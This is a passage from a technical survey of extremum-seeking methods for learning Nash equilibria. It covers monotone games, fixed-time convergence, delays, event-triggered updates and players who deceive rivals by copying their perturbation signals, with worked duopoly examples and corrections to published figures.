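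Other methods for merely monotone games were available, but they don't suit extremum seeking. The extragradient method, for example, takes a trial step, finds the slopes there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. It needs two sets of slopes per update, and Krilašević explains that estimation schemes can supply only one. In 2019 Malitsky published the golden ratio algorithm, which needs only one set, and in 2020 Gadjov and Pavel gave a continuous-time version.

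Krilašević and Grammatico combined that version with extremum seeking in their 2021 paper on monotone games. With payoffs to maximise, each player follows

dz_i/dt = γ_i ε_i (û_i − z_i),

dû_i/dt = γ_i ε_i (z_i − û_i + ξ_i),

dξ_i/dt = γ_i [(2/a_i) sin(ω_i t) J_i − ξ_i].

The last equation demodulates the payoff and smooths the result into a slope estimate ξ_i. The perturbation must be fastest, then the filter, then the action and its copy. Once averaging has removed the perturbation and the filter has settled, the system with unit gains reduces to the equations in the illustration above. The theorem guarantees semi-global practical convergence to the set of equilibria.

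The speed of the filter matters because a delayed slope estimate makes circling players drift outwards. With equal gains in the circling game, the averaged equations converge for ε below about 0.44 and diverge above it. The paper reports convergence with ε = 1, so the printed settings are probably not the ones used for the plot. The same game also breaks the theorem's assumption that each cost is strictly convex in the player's own action. The proof doesn't appear to use that assumption, so this slip is harmless.

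The second simulation is the market with a price-setting regulator, here with three producers and a demand of 350. The costs imply an equilibrium price of about 43.3, and the players converged to the equilibrium. The regulator is effectively another multiplier, with a payoff linear in the price. Krilašević and Grammatico also added noise to the producers' measurements, with 200 runs at each noise level, and the final prices followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Plain gradient play would also converge in this market because the producers' costs damp the oscillation. Only the circling game therefore shows that the copies are necessary.

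### Shared limits in merely monotone games

The copies and the projections are hard to combine. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Krilašević and Grammatico show that projection can increase the sum of squares on which the proof depends. They left open whether the projected version converges.

Krilašević and Grammatico (2023), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, avoided projections altogether. They write the shared limits as g_j(u) ≤ 0, where each g_j is convex but need not be linear. Actions follow the golden ratio rule, with slopes reduced by the price of each limit. The multipliers have copies too:

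dλ_j/dt = G_j λ_j (g_j(u) − λ_j + w_j),  dw_j/dt = λ_j − w_j,

where G_j is a gain. Because λ_j multiplies the whole right-hand side, a positive multiplier can never cross zero.

For the same reason, a multiplier that starts at zero stays there, even if the players violate its limit. The equations therefore have false equilibria, where a limit is violated but its multiplier is zero. Krilašević and Grammatico prove that these points are unstable, since any positive multiplier grows while its limit is violated, and they exclude starts with a zero multiplier. They also need an assumption that keeps the false equilibria separate from the true ones.

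Recovery can still be slow. If a multiplier has shrunk to 10^(−10) during a long period within the limits, and the players then exceed the limit by 0.1, the multiplier needs at least 230 time units to return to 1 with a gain of one. A higher gain speeds up this growth, but it also makes the multiplier shrink further beforehand.

The right gain depends on how steep the payoffs are compared with the limits, and the players don't know this in advance. The 2023 method therefore adapts the gain G_j, which rises while the violation is large, stops rising once the violation is small, and never exceeds a preset maximum. This makes the algorithm a hybrid system, and Krilašević and Grammatico prove that it switches only finitely often. In a two-player test with known slopes, they compared the adaptive gain with fixed gains of 1, 100 and 100,000. The fixed gain of 100 worked best, 100,000 was slowest,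 and the adaptive gain almost matched 100.

With measured payoffs, the guarantee is again semi-global and practical. The players don't need to know their payoff functions, but they need to know how their actions affect the shared limits.

**Reducing oscillation in oil production.** Operators inject gas into old oil wells to raise production, and each well has a best injection rate that changes slowly over time. Krilašević and Grammatico simulated four wells whose injection rates shared the limit x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 4x_4 ≤ 200. The perturbations made total production oscillate, but fading them out would have stopped the wells from tracking later changes in the best rates. To reduce the oscillation, they paired the wells and perturbed the two wells in each pair in opposite directions.

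Without the limit, each well's slope is zero at its best rate, so the oscillation in total production is small. With the limit, the slopes at the optimum are in the ratio 1:2:3:4, so equal and opposite perturbations don't cancel. The scheme therefore treats the amplitudes as additional actions in the game, with a payoff that rewards better cancellation. Cancellation requires the first well's amplitude to be twice the second's, and the third's to be a third larger than the fourth's. In the simulation, one amplitude in each pair settled near the allowed minimum of 5, as these ratios suggest. The oscillation in total production was 51% smaller than with fixed amplitudes of 5, although some of the perturbations were larger. The wells exceeded the shared limit at times during the first half hour.

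Krilašević and Grammatico argue that this game is monotone because the injection rates affect the amplitudes' payoff but not the other way round. That isn't enough for monotonicity, because a strong one-way influence can still push two profiles apart for a time. The one-way dependence does help explain the result, however, since the injection rates can settle first and leave the amplitudes with a fixed problem.

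### Several equilibria, and games without monotonicity

A merely monotone game with concave payoffs can have a continuum of equilibria, and the 2021 theorem guarantees only that the players approach this set. Where in the set they end up depends on the starting point and any noise, as it did for the two cooperating firms whose best outputs formed a line.

Krilašević and Grammatico describe monotonicity as the weakest assumption in use for games with continuous actions. Some games that aren't monotone become so when the payoffs are rescaled with Rosen's weights, and potential games have their own guarantees. For other games, the available proofs are local. Poveda and Teel's theorem doesn't give a global result for these games, because it requires a rule that already works for players who know their slopes. With lagging copies, the players in the runaway game with b = c = 2 still escape, but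 at a rate of 0.62 instead of 1.

A bounded version of the runaway game shows what happens with several isolated equilibria. Let

J_1 = −½u_1² + 2u_1 tanh(u_2),  J_2 = −½u_2² + 2u_2 tanh(u_1).

The equilibrium at (0, 0) is still unstable, but there are now two stable ones, at about (1.9, 1.9) and (−1.9, −1.9). If the players start at (1, −0.5) and learn equally fast, they end at the positive equilibrium. If player 1 learns much faster, it first moves to its best reply of about −0.9, and both players end at the negative equilibrium. Since a player's learning rate is k_i a_i²/2, changing one player's perturbation amplitude can change which equilibrium both reach.

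## Faster convergence, delays and sparse updates, from 2015

In 1958 a paper in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* argued that extremum seeking would be too slow to be practical for systems with many adjustable parameters and several time lags. Oliveira, who recounts this in *Extremum Seeking Control*, adds that researchers have since studied both obstacles. Games have both, because every player adds a parameter and payoffs often respond to actions after a delay.

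The basic rule is slow partly because small perturbations give a weak signal. In the duopoly, if firm 1's price is 1 too high and swings by 0.05, its profit of about 889 varies by only 0.5. The rule is also slow because players need separate perturbation frequencies. If fifty players spread their frequencies between 30 and 60 radians per second, neighboring frequencies are only about 0.6 apart on average, and learning has to be slower than these gaps.

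### Sharing frequencies

*Dither Re-Use in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Kutadinata, Moase and Manzie, 2015) proved that two players can use the same perturbation signal if each has a weak enough effect on the other's cost. The stability result is non-local, and in simulations the players converged acceptably with fewer signals.

A symmetric game shows what "weak enough" involves. Let

J_1 = −½u_1² + b u_1u_2 + d u_2,  J_2 = −½u_2² + b u_1u_2 + d u_1.

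The equilibrium is (0, 0) for any d, because neither player controls the term multiplied by d. If the players share a signal with equal amplitudes, each adds the effect of the other's action to its own slope. Both then settle at d/(1 − 2b) if b is below ½. With separate frequencies, they would settle at zero for any positive b below 1. The error from sharing a signal is 0.056 when b = d = 0.05 and 2 when b = d = 0.4.

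Reusing frequencies helps most when each player affects only a few others. If players stand in a row and each affects only its immediate neighbours, two alternating frequencies are enough for a row of any length. However, someone has to assign the frequencies and must know roughly which players interact.

### A time limit that holds from any start

Under exponential convergence, players who start farther away take longer. With dx/dt = −x, every tenfold increase in the starting distance adds 2.3 time units. In a fixed-time system, one time limit covers all starting points. The standard example is

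dx/dt = −x^(1/3) − x³.

Far from zero, the cubic term dominates. On its own, it would bring x down to 1 from any higher value within ½ time unit. Below 1, the cube root dominates. It shrinks more slowly than x does, so x reaches zero instead of only approaching it. This takes at most 3/2 time units from x = 1, so x reaches zero from any positive start within 2 time units.

| Start | Time to reach 0.01 under dx/dt = −x | Time to reach 0 under the fixed-time equation |
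|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 1.67 |

Poveda, Krstić and Başar (2020), in *Fixed-Time Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Cooperative Games*, brought this idea to extremum seeking in games. In payoff form, their rule is

dû_i/dt = k s_i (|s|^(−α_1) + |s|^(−α_2)),

where s_i is player i's estimate of its own slope, |s| is the length of the vector of all players' slopes, α_1 lies between 0 and 1, and α_2 is negative. With α_1 = 2/3, α_2 = −2 and k = 1, a single player with payoff −x²/2 follows the equation above. All players multiply their slopes by the same factor, so on average they follow the same path as in gradient play, only at a different speed.

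In a strongly monotone game with constant κ, the length |s| shrinks at least as fast as

d|s|/dt = −kκ (|s|^(1−α_1) + |s|^(1−α_2)).

The players therefore converge within (1/α_1 − 1/α_2)/(kκ), which is again 2 for the values above. Poveda and colleagues state a looser bound of the same kind, and a similar one for potential games. A designer who knows a lower bound on κ can choose k so that the players converge within any given time.

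They tested the rule on a three-player quadratic game with k = 1 and amplitudes of 0.1. The players reached the equilibrium before the deadline, and from starting points between −15 and 15 they did much better than players who used the 2012 rule with the same parameters. The paper gives κ, the strong monotonicity constant, as 4.35, but that is the smallest eigenvalue of the game's matrix. By the definition of strong monotonicity, κ is about 3.44, which moves the deadline from about 2.8 time units to 3.6.

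### What survives estimation, and what players must share

Players who estimate their slopes from payoffs reach only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but they still do so within the time limit. In *Fixed-Time Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Time-Varying Networks*, Poveda, Krstić and Başar make the same distinction between exact convergence with known slopes and practical convergence without them. Players who start farther away or want a smaller final error can keep the same gain k, but they need a faster filter, a smaller amplitude and a faster perturbation, chosen in that order. The three-player simulation used a base perturbation period of 0.0001 time units, which may be too short for a physical system to follow.

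The powers in the rule also magnify errors. With the cube root, a slope error of 0.001 at the equilibrium produces a speed of 0.1. Far from the equilibrium, a slope of 20 produces a speed of about 8,000, whereas the bounded schemes cap the speed.

The rule is not strictly payoff-based, because |s| depends on every player's slope. Each player keeps an estimate of all N slopes and compares its estimates with those of its neighbours. The network must meet the same conditions as in the consensus scheme of Menon and Baras. Players don't need to reveal their payoff functions or their actions, but they do share slope estimates, and a firm might not want to tell its rivals how its profit responds to its price.

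In a potential game, players don't need this exchange. If each applies the powers only to its own slope, every player still moves uphill on the common function. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025) use such a rule in *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* for potential games whose payoffs come from a nonlinear plant. Earlier proofs required the plant to be much faster than the learning, while the new theorem instead requires a limit on how strongly the two affect each other.

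Suppose that the players and the plant would each settle in fixed time if the other held still. Let γ_1 describe how large an error in the plant can keep the players from settling, and γ_2 the reverse. The whole system settles in fixed time if

γ_1(γ_2(r)) < r for every r > 0,

so an error that passes once around the loop comes back smaller. This removes the need for separate speeds, but the players must know their slopes from a model. A payoff-based version would still have to perturb slowly enough for the plant to respond.

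Fixed-time rules also help when the equilibrium moves. With ordinary gradient play, players trail the equilibrium by a distance proportional to its speed. If both equilibrium prices in the duopoly rise by 0.01 per second, the firms' prices stay about 0.32 too low at the slower learning rate of 0.031 per second. Poveda, Krstić and Başar show in *Fixed-Time Seeking and Tracking of Time-Varying Nash Equilibria in Noncooperative Games* that players who know their slopes can eliminate this lag within a fixed time.

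### Perturbations that fade

In the scheme of Zahedi and colleagues, which removes the lasting oscillation and also covers payoffs from a dynamic system, player i follows

dû_i/dt = k_i (J_i − n_i) sin(ω_i t),  da_i/dt = −c_i a_i + b_i c_i (J_i − n_i),

where n_i is a running average of its payoff. Once the payoff settles, the amplitude a_i decays at the rate c_i, and the bias from non-quadratic payoffs disappears with it.

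The learning speed also fades, but here in proportion to a_i rather than its square, because the amplitude of the demodulating sine wave stays constant. If a single player starts learning at the rate r and its a_i decays as e^(−ct), its error never falls below e^(−r/c) of its initial value. For r = 0.2 per second, a decay rate of c = 0.02 per second leaves 0.005% of the error, but c = 0.2 leaves 37%. The amplitude a_i therefore has to fade much more slowly than the player learns.

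This also weakens the theorem of exponential convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. When all amplitudes are zero and the running averages have settled, the players stay wherever they are. The proof assumes positive amplitudes to show that the players learn, and then lets the amplitudes go to zero.

The same weakness appears when the game changes. If the best action drifts slowly, J_i − n_i stays close to zero and the player doesn't notice. A sudden rise in payoff restarts the perturbation when b_i is positive, but a sudden fall can make the amplitude negative, which would move the player toward lower payoffs. Zahedi and colleagues choose the parameters to keep the amplitude positive, but this is hard to ensure without knowing how the game will change.

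The sine waves of Stanković and Johansson shrink over time, so the players converge to the equilibrium without bias. The waves avoid the stall by shrinking as a power of time instead of exponentially. A player could also raise its gain as its amplitude falls, but this would amplify measurement noise.

### How much delay the players can tolerate

Suppose player j's action takes D_j seconds to affect the payoffs. Player i then measures J_i(u_1(t − D_1), …, u_N(t − D_N)).

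A delay first upsets demodulation, because the perturbation returns out of step. If the player ignores this, its slope estimate contains a factor of cos(ω_i D_i). At 30 radians per second, a delay of only 0.1 seconds makes this factor −0.99, so the player moves away from its best response. Oliveira and colleagues send the perturbation early, as

μ_i = a_i sin(ω_i(t + D_i)),

and demodulate with sin(ω_i t). The two are then in step when the payoff arrives. Each player needs to know its own delay accurately. At the same frequency, an error of more than 0.05 seconds still reverses the sign.

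Even with the correct phase, players respond to old information. In a quadratic game, player i's average slope estimate is

s_i(t) = Σ_j H_ij e_j(t − D_j),

where e_j is again player j's distance from its equilibrium action. If all delays are equal, each mode of the game follows

dx/dt = −λ x(t − D).

This is stable only if λD is below π/2. At λD = π/2, x = cos(λt) solves the equation, because a quarter-cycle delay turns the cosine into a sine. The correction then arrives late enough to sustain the oscillation, and any longer delay makes the oscillation grow.

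In the duopoly, the gap between the two prices closes at 0.094 per second, so the firms can tolerate an equal delay of up to about 16.8 seconds. Price errors in the same direction shrink more slowly and would still die out with a delay of up to about 50 seconds. With a delay of 30 seconds, the firms would correct their overall price level, but the gap between their prices would swing ever more widely.

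### Predicting the current slope

A single player can undo the delay because it remembers its own moves. Its current error is the old error plus the distance it has moved since:

e(t) = e(t − D) + û(t) − û(t − D).

Multiplying by the curvature H gives the slope at the current estimate:

H e(t) = s(t) + H [û(t) − û(t − D)].

If the player follows this predicted slope, the delay disappears from its average equation. The formula contains H, the curvature of the payoff, which the player doesn't know but can estimate from the same measurements. At the peak, the payoff dips twice per perturbation cycle, and the player can infer the curvature from the size of the dip. Multiplying the payoff by −(8/a²) cos(2ωt) and averaging gives H. This signal is faint. For firm 1 in the duopoly, with a = 0.05, its amplitude is about 0.006 in a profit of 889.

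With several players, the correct prediction for player i is

s_i(t) + Σ_j H_ij [û_j(t) − û_j(t − D_j)].

Player i can supply only the term for j = i. To measure H_ij, it would need to know player j's perturbation, because this coefficient appears in the payoff only as a multiple of μ_i μ_j. It would also need player j's delay and recent moves. Oliveira and colleagues therefore have each player correct for its own delay alone, using its own estimated curvature and a low-pass filter. Without the filter, and with an exact curvature estimate, the average system becomes

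de_i/dt = K_i [H_ii e_i(t) + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij e_j(t − D_j)],

where K_i is the average learning gain, k_i a_i²/2 in the original rule.

The proof treats the other players' delays, which remain, as disturbances that pass from player to player, and uses a small-gain argument to show that they die out. Oliveira and colleagues limit these disturbances by multiplying every interaction term in the payoffs by a parameter ε between 0 and 1. If ε is small enough, the players converge locally to a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, even with long and unequal delays. The simplified system above needs only diagonal dominance to be stable at any delay, because each player's pull towards its target outweighs the combined push from the others. The requirement for still weaker interactions probably comes from the filter, the estimated curvature and the method of proof.

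How much the predictor helps also depends on how weak the coupling is. With delays of 30 seconds and the original gains, the predictor makes the duopoly stable, and errors shrink at about 0.014 per second. The firms could get the same speed without a predictor by cutting their gains to 30% of their original values. The predictor allows higher gains, but even with unlimited gains the rate can't exceed (ln 2)/30, or about 0.023 per second, because each firm still responds to where the other was 30 seconds ago. The 2 in this formula is the ratio of a firm's own curvature to its coupling. If the ratio were 20, the limit would be 0.1 per second.

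### Heat and other partial differential equations

A delay is the simplest case of an action that travels through space before it affects the payoff. A transport equation describes the signal, which moves without changing shape. Oliveira and colleagues also treat actions that spread like heat, governed by a diffusion equation. They mention financial markets, where the Black–Scholes model contains such an equation, and suggest that one player might act through social opinion while another acts through an epidemic.

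Sending the perturbation early isn't enough here, because diffusion also weakens it. If a player heats one end of a rod of length L and the payoff depends on the insulated far end, a fast sine wave shrinks by a factor of about

½ exp(L √(ω/2d)),

where d is the diffusion coefficient. When the exponent is 5, the factor is 74, so a player who wants a swing of 0.05 at the far end has to apply one of 3.7. High frequencies suit averaging but make this problem worse.

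The player works backwards through the heat equation to find the input that produces the desired sine wave at the far end. In place of the delay predictor, it uses a feedback law that compensates for diffusion, again based on estimates of its own slope and curvature. The guarantee is again local convergence to a small neighbourhood. Oliveira and colleagues prove it for games in which every player acts through diffusion, each with its own coefficient, and for a duopoly in which one player has a delay and the other acts through diffusion. They also simulate a mixed two-player game. Neither player needs to know what kind of system the other uses.

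### Updating only when the slope has changed

Players whose controllers communicate over a busy network may want to send fewer updates. Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Duopoly Games via Event-Triggered Control*, let each player hold its speed of adjustment constant until its slope estimate has changed enough. If t_last is the time of the last update, the player updates again when

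|s_i(t_last) − s_i(t)| > σ_i |s_i(t)|.

With σ_i = 0.85 and a slope of 1 at the last update, the player waits to update again until its slope falls below 0.54 or rises above 6.7. Waiting reduces the number of messages, but the player still experiments continuously because the perturbation never stops. The device that sets the action therefore has to generate the perturbation locally.

Rodrigues and colleagues simulated the duopoly for 250 seconds with σ_1 = 0.85 and σ_2 = 0.95, and the prices approached the equilibrium. Firm 1 updated 549 times, on average once every 0.46 seconds, or about once every two perturbation cycles. Firm 2 updated 569 times, on average once every 0.44 seconds. *Distributed Event-Triggered Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Games* (2025) extends the method to any number of players in quadratic games with diagonal dominance. Both papers prove local exponential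 convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Both theorems also include a minimum time between updates, but the proof of this part has a gap. It uses the combined size of all the players' slopes, while each player checks only its own. In the simulated duopoly, firm 2 starts at its equilibrium price while firm 1 starts too high. Firm 2's average slope is positive at first and later turns negative. With σ_2 = 0.95, firm 2 updates each time its slope roughly halves. A slope that passes through zero halves infinitely often before it gets there, so the rule requires infinitely many updates in a finite time. This doesn't show up in a computer simulation because the simulation advances in small steps. Adding a small constant to the threshold would restore a minimum time but would slightly increase the final error.

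### Moving at a constant speed

Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding-Mode Nash Equilibrium Seeking for a Quadratic Duopoly Game*, use only the sign of the slope:

dû_i/dt = K_i sgn(s_i).

Each player moves at a constant speed K_i and doesn't slow down as it approaches its target. The average system reaches the equilibrium exactly, within a time of at most

|s(0)| / min(|H_11|K_1 − |H_12|K_2, |H_22|K_2 − |H_21|K_1).

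This limit grows with the starting distance, unlike a fixed-time limit. Both terms in the minimum must also be positive, so in the duopoly neither firm may move more than twice as fast as the other, whereas the original rule lets the firms choose their gains independently.

The simulation covered 150 seconds, with K_1 = K_2 = 0.6 and starting prices of 50 and 36.67. The formula gives a limit of about 25 seconds for these settings. In the average system, the firms reach the equilibrium after 11.1 seconds, the time firm 1 needs to lower its price by 6.67 at 0.6 per second. With the gains used earlier for the duopoly, the original rule would take about 134 seconds to bring both average prices within 0.05 of the equilibrium. Rodrigues and colleagues don't give a settling time, but they report that the slope estimates quickly came close to zero.

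The printed rule multiplies the profit by a sine wave and takes the sign of the product. Profits are positive in this market, so the product always has the sign of the sine wave, whatever the slope is, and on average the prices wouldn't move. The proof averages the product before taking its sign, a step the printed rule leaves out. A working controller has to do the same with a filter, or at least use one to subtract the constant part of the profit first. Either filter takes time to respond, and near the equilibrium that lag makes the prices overshoot and switch direction repeatedly.

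## Players who exploit each other's perturbations, from 2024

The convergence theorems assume that no player uses another player's perturbation signal. In 2024 Tang and colleagues studied a deceiver, a player who adds a copy of a rival's signal to its own action. The rival, or victim, still follows the extremum seeking rule correctly, but it measures the wrong slope and settles on a different action than it otherwise would.

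### How a copied signal shifts the equilibrium

Suppose player 1 knows player 2's perturbation μ_2 and plays

u_1 = û_1 + μ_1 + δμ_2,

where δ is a number of its choice. It updates û_1 as before, and player 2 changes nothing. Player 1's action now moves in step with player 2's perturbation, so player 2 makes the same kind of error as players who share a frequency by accident. The average system becomes

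dû_1/dt = (k_1a_1²/2) ∂J_1/∂u_1,

dû_2/dt = (k_2a_2²/2) [∂J_2/∂u_2 + δ ∂J_2/∂u_1].

Player 1 still measures its own slope correctly because μ_2 is uncorrelated with μ_1. Player 1 also controls the size of player 2's error through δ.

A deceptive equilibrium is a point where both right-hand sides are zero and to which the average system converges exponentially from nearby. If payoffs are concave in each player's own action, the deceiver is playing its best response there, while the victim usually isn't. The deceiver can therefore change δ to move the pair of actions only along its own best-response curve.

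Tang and colleagues also describe the result as an equilibrium of a different game, in which the victim's payoff has the slope in square brackets. The deceptive equilibrium is a true Nash equilibrium of that game if the altered payoff is still concave in the victim's action. Their stability theorem, which doesn't require this concavity, assumes that the original game has one Nash equilibrium and that gradient play converges to it exponentially from every starting point. The deceptive equilibrium is then stable, at least for small δ. Players who start close enough to it converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of it whose size is of order a + 1/ω.

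### The duopoly under deception

In the duopoly from the earlier sections, let firm 1 deceive firm 2. Firm 2 now follows

150 + 5u_1 − 10u_2 + δ(5u_2 − 150),

while firm 1 still settles at u_1 = 25 + u_2/2. Together these give

u_2 = (275 − 150δ)/(7.5 − 5δ).

The figures below come from this formula, not from a simulation.

| δ | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
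|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 888.9 | 222.2 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 1,125 | 250 |
| 0.75 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 1,388.9 | 222.2 |
| 0.9 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 1,680.6 | 138.9 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Whenever firm 2 tries a slightly higher price, firm 1's price also rises at that moment, which shifts customers to firm 2. Firm 2 therefore underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its price, and it charges more. When δ is small, this helps both firms, because firm 1 responds to the higher price by raising its own. Once δ passes 0.75, firm 2 earns less than at the Nash equilibrium.

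Firm 2 does best at δ = 0.5, which is also the slope of firm 1's best response, since firm 1 raises its price by 0.5 for each unit that firm 2 adds. At this δ, firm 1's deception in effect makes firm 2 a Stackelberg leader, because firm 2 follows the total slope of its profit, including firm 1's reaction. In a similar game where δ and the slope of the deceiver's best response had opposite signs, even a small δ would reduce the victim's profit.

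Tang and colleagues reverse the roles in their simulation, so that firm 2 deceives firm 1. Firm 2 aims for a profit of 1,000 and reaches it at δ = 0.7929. The same kind of calculation gives prices of 58.3 and 44.1 at that value, and firm 1's profit falls from 888.9 to 828.4.

They call it benevolent deception when the victim also gains. With firm 2 as the deceiver, this happens for δ between 0 and 0.75, where firm 2's profit lies between 222.2 and 888.9. They also prove a condition under which a deceiver in a larger quadratic game can raise other players' payoffs along with its own. In their three-player example, the deceiver's payoff rises from −22.5 to −5 and both other players gain. In the duopoly, however, the deception benefits the firms but not their customers, who pay higher prices to both.

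### Steering towards a target profit

A deceiver who doesn't know the payoff formulas can't calculate the right δ. It can instead adjust δ according to its own payoff. With player 1 as the deceiver, the rule is

dδ/dt = ε(J_target − J_1).

If a larger δ raises the deceiver's payoff, ε must be positive. Then δ grows while the payoff is below the target and stops when the payoff reaches it. Engineers call this integral feedback because δ accumulates the shortfall over time. The theorem requires ε to be small so that the actions settle much faster than δ changes.

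The target also has to be attainable. Some δ must produce it at a stable deceptive equilibrium, and ε must have the correct sign for how the deceiver's payoff changes with δ there. The deceiver therefore needs to know whether its payoff rises or falls as δ increases, though it could probably find out by trying a small δ and watching its payoff.

In the simulated duopoly, δ took about 100 seconds to reach 0.8, and the profits oscillated during that time. Tang and colleagues tested another version in which δ responds to the current shortfall as well as the accumulated one, which removed the oscillations. They suggest that smoother transitions make the deception harder to notice, but they don't test any detection method.

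They conclude that, in duopolies with equal marginal costs, a deceiver can attain any profit it wants, with ε as large as it likes. This is a local result about the equations, which stay stable for δ below 1.5 but stop describing a possible market at a lower δ. At δ = 1, the deceiver already serves all 100 units of demand at a price of 50 and earns 2,000. A higher profit target would require the victim to sell a negative quantity.

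In other games, the deceiver's payoff is limited even in the mathematical model. In another two-player example, with costs turned into payoffs, the deceiver earns −0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and at most 4.83 under deception, at δ = 5/9. If it aims for more, integral feedback keeps raising δ without reaching the target, and the players' actions become unstable once δ passes 5/3.

### When both players deceive

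Each firm in the duopoly can also copy the other's signal. If firm 1 uses δ_1 and firm 2 uses δ_2, both below 2, the prices settle only if

(2 − δ_1)(2 − δ_2) > 1.

A single deceiver can use a δ of up to 1.5, but two firms that use the same δ have to keep it below 1. When both use exactly 1, each follows the sum of its two slopes, as it would if they had accidentally chosen the same frequency and phase, and both prices rise without limit.

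Tang and colleagues simulated firms with target profits of 1,200 and 1,800. The firms reached these targets with δ_1 = 0.459 and δ_2 = 0.848, at prices that work out to about 69.8 and 55.8. Their combined profit was 2.7 times that at the Nash equilibrium. As when firms accidentally share a frequency, this increase depends on the model's fixed total demand.

The theorem covers mutual deception only if the two targets are attainable together. Firms that choose their targets separately have no guarantee of this.

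### Games that resist deception

The deceiver exploits the effect of its own action on the victim's payoff. If this effect is zero at the Nash equilibrium (∂J_2/∂u_1 = 0), the extra term in the victim's slope vanishes there and the equilibrium does not move for any δ. This holds when all players maximise the same total, because every slope of the total is zero at its maximum.

Tang and colleagues prove immunity under a stricter condition, which keeps the victim's whole best-response curve in place. The victim's slope in the deceiver's action must be a constant multiple c of its slope in its own action. Deception then only multiplies the victim's slope by 1 + cδ. In payoff form, their example of an immune victim is player 1 with

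J_1 = −(3/2)(u_1 + u_2/3)² − 7(u_1 + u_2/3).

Only u_1 + u_2/3 matters to this player, so changing u_2 has the same effect on it as changing u_1 by a third as much.

If the term −7u_2/3 became −4u_2/3, player 1 would be vulnerable. The Nash equilibrium would stay the same, because player 1 doesn't control u_2. A designer could therefore protect a player by adding a payment that depends only on the other player's action.

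No choice of the customers' preference p makes the duopoly immune in the strict sense, but a payment could protect its equilibrium. If firm 2 had to pay 33.3 for each unit of firm 1's price, firm 1's price would have no net effect on firm 2's profit at the Nash equilibrium, so firm 1 couldn't move that equilibrium by deception. The designer would need to know the equilibrium to set the payment.

Immunity keeps the equilibrium from moving but does not guarantee that it stays stable. In the example above, c is 1/3, so a deceiver who sets δ below −3 reverses the victim's learning and drives the victim away from its best response.

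### Random signals and larger markets

The 2024 scheme relies on sine waves. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extended it to players who use the random perturbations of Liu and Krstic. A deceiver must measure the victim's random signal as it happens, because it can't predict the signal from its frequency. It must also know the amplitude and the function that turns the signal into a perturbation.

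Given those measurements, the average system has the same form as before. The theorem covers quadratic games with diagonal dominance, and its guarantee is local and probabilistic, like the guarantee for honest players who use random signals.

The paper also gives an explicit range of safe δ. In its example, the guarantee covers δ between −1/3 and 1/3, while the true upper limit is 5/3. The deceiver needs only δ = 0.1989 to raise its payoff from −0.5 to 2, and the victim's falls from 1 to about 0.06. Here the deceiver's best response slopes downwards while δ is positive, so the victim loses from the start.

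*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) studies markets with any number of firms. Customers have a resistance R_k to firm k's product, and the product's appeal is 1/R_k. A firm deceived by firm k sets its price as if that appeal were (1 − δ)/R_k. The same δ therefore has a larger effect when firm k's product is more appealing. The paper guarantees stability when δ is between −1 and 1.

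In its example with three firms, firm 1 deceives firm 3 to raise its own profit from 950.7 to 1,200, with δ = 2.486. These figures contain an error. The printed matrix gives firm 3's profit the same curvature as firm 1's, 2.18, but the paper's sales formula gives 1.93. With the correct value, firm 1 earns about 1,071 at the Nash equilibrium and needs a δ of only about 1.09 to reach 1,200. The deception is also benevolent, since firm 3's profit rises from about 602 to 616 and firm 2 gains as well.

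### Players who can't move in every direction

Some players, such as the wheeled robots described earlier, can't move directly in every direction. Engineers call such systems non-holonomic. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) studies players who jointly steer one state, such as a point on a sphere. Each player can push the state only in certain directions, which depend on where the state is.

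At what the paper calls a leafwise Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by moving the state a short way along the paths open to it alone. A deceiver adds γ times the victim's control signal to its own. The victim's signal then also moves the state along the deceiver's direction, f_1, so the victim's direction changes from f_2 to f_2 + γf_1.

Abdelgalil and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium remains stable and moves smoothly when γ is small enough. To first order, the shift is proportional to how fast the victim's payoff changes in the deceiver's direction.

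In one of their examples, the state is a point (x_1, x_2, x_3) on the upper half of a sphere of radius one. Apart from a constant, the deceiver's payoff is x_2 + x_3 and the victim's is x_1 + x_3. Without deception, the players settle at the top of the sphere, where each gets 1. With deception, they settle at

(0, γ, 1)/√(1 + γ²),

which is stable for every γ. The deceiver does best at γ = 1, where it gets 1.41 and the victim gets 0.71.

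Mutual deception can break this scheme. If each player tilts the other's direction, the two directions may coincide, so the players can no longer move the state in every direction. The deceiver also needs a lot of information in this setting, because it has to copy the victim's entire control signal, which in the payoff-based version depends on the victim's measured payoff.

### How a rival could learn the signal

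Tang and colleagues compare the perturbation to a secret key in cryptography. A player uses the perturbation to encode its slope in the payoff and then to recover the slope. Their analysis assumes that the deceiver already knows the perturbation. The 2025 paper on random signals likewise leaves the question of how to obtain the measurements to future work.

In the duopoly, a firm could probably work out the frequency and phase of its rival's sine wave from its own profit alone. Near the Nash equilibrium, a perturbation of 0.05 in firm 2's price makes firm 1's profit swing by 3.3 on either side of its average. Firm 1's own perturbation barely affects its profit there, because its price is close to its best response. This follows from the model, but none of these papers tests such an attack.

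The copy also has to stay in phase with the original. Tang and colleagues show that a phase error φ multiplies the effect of δ by cos φ, so a quarter-cycle error removes the effect and a larger one can reverse it. In their duopoly simulation, the victim's frequency was about 7,878 radians per second. If the deceiver misjudged it by 0.016 radians per second, or two parts in a million, the copy would be a quarter-cycle out of phase after 100 seconds, about the time δ took to settle. So a deceiver would have to keep tracking the signal rather than measure its frequency only once.

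### Detecting the copy and changing the signal

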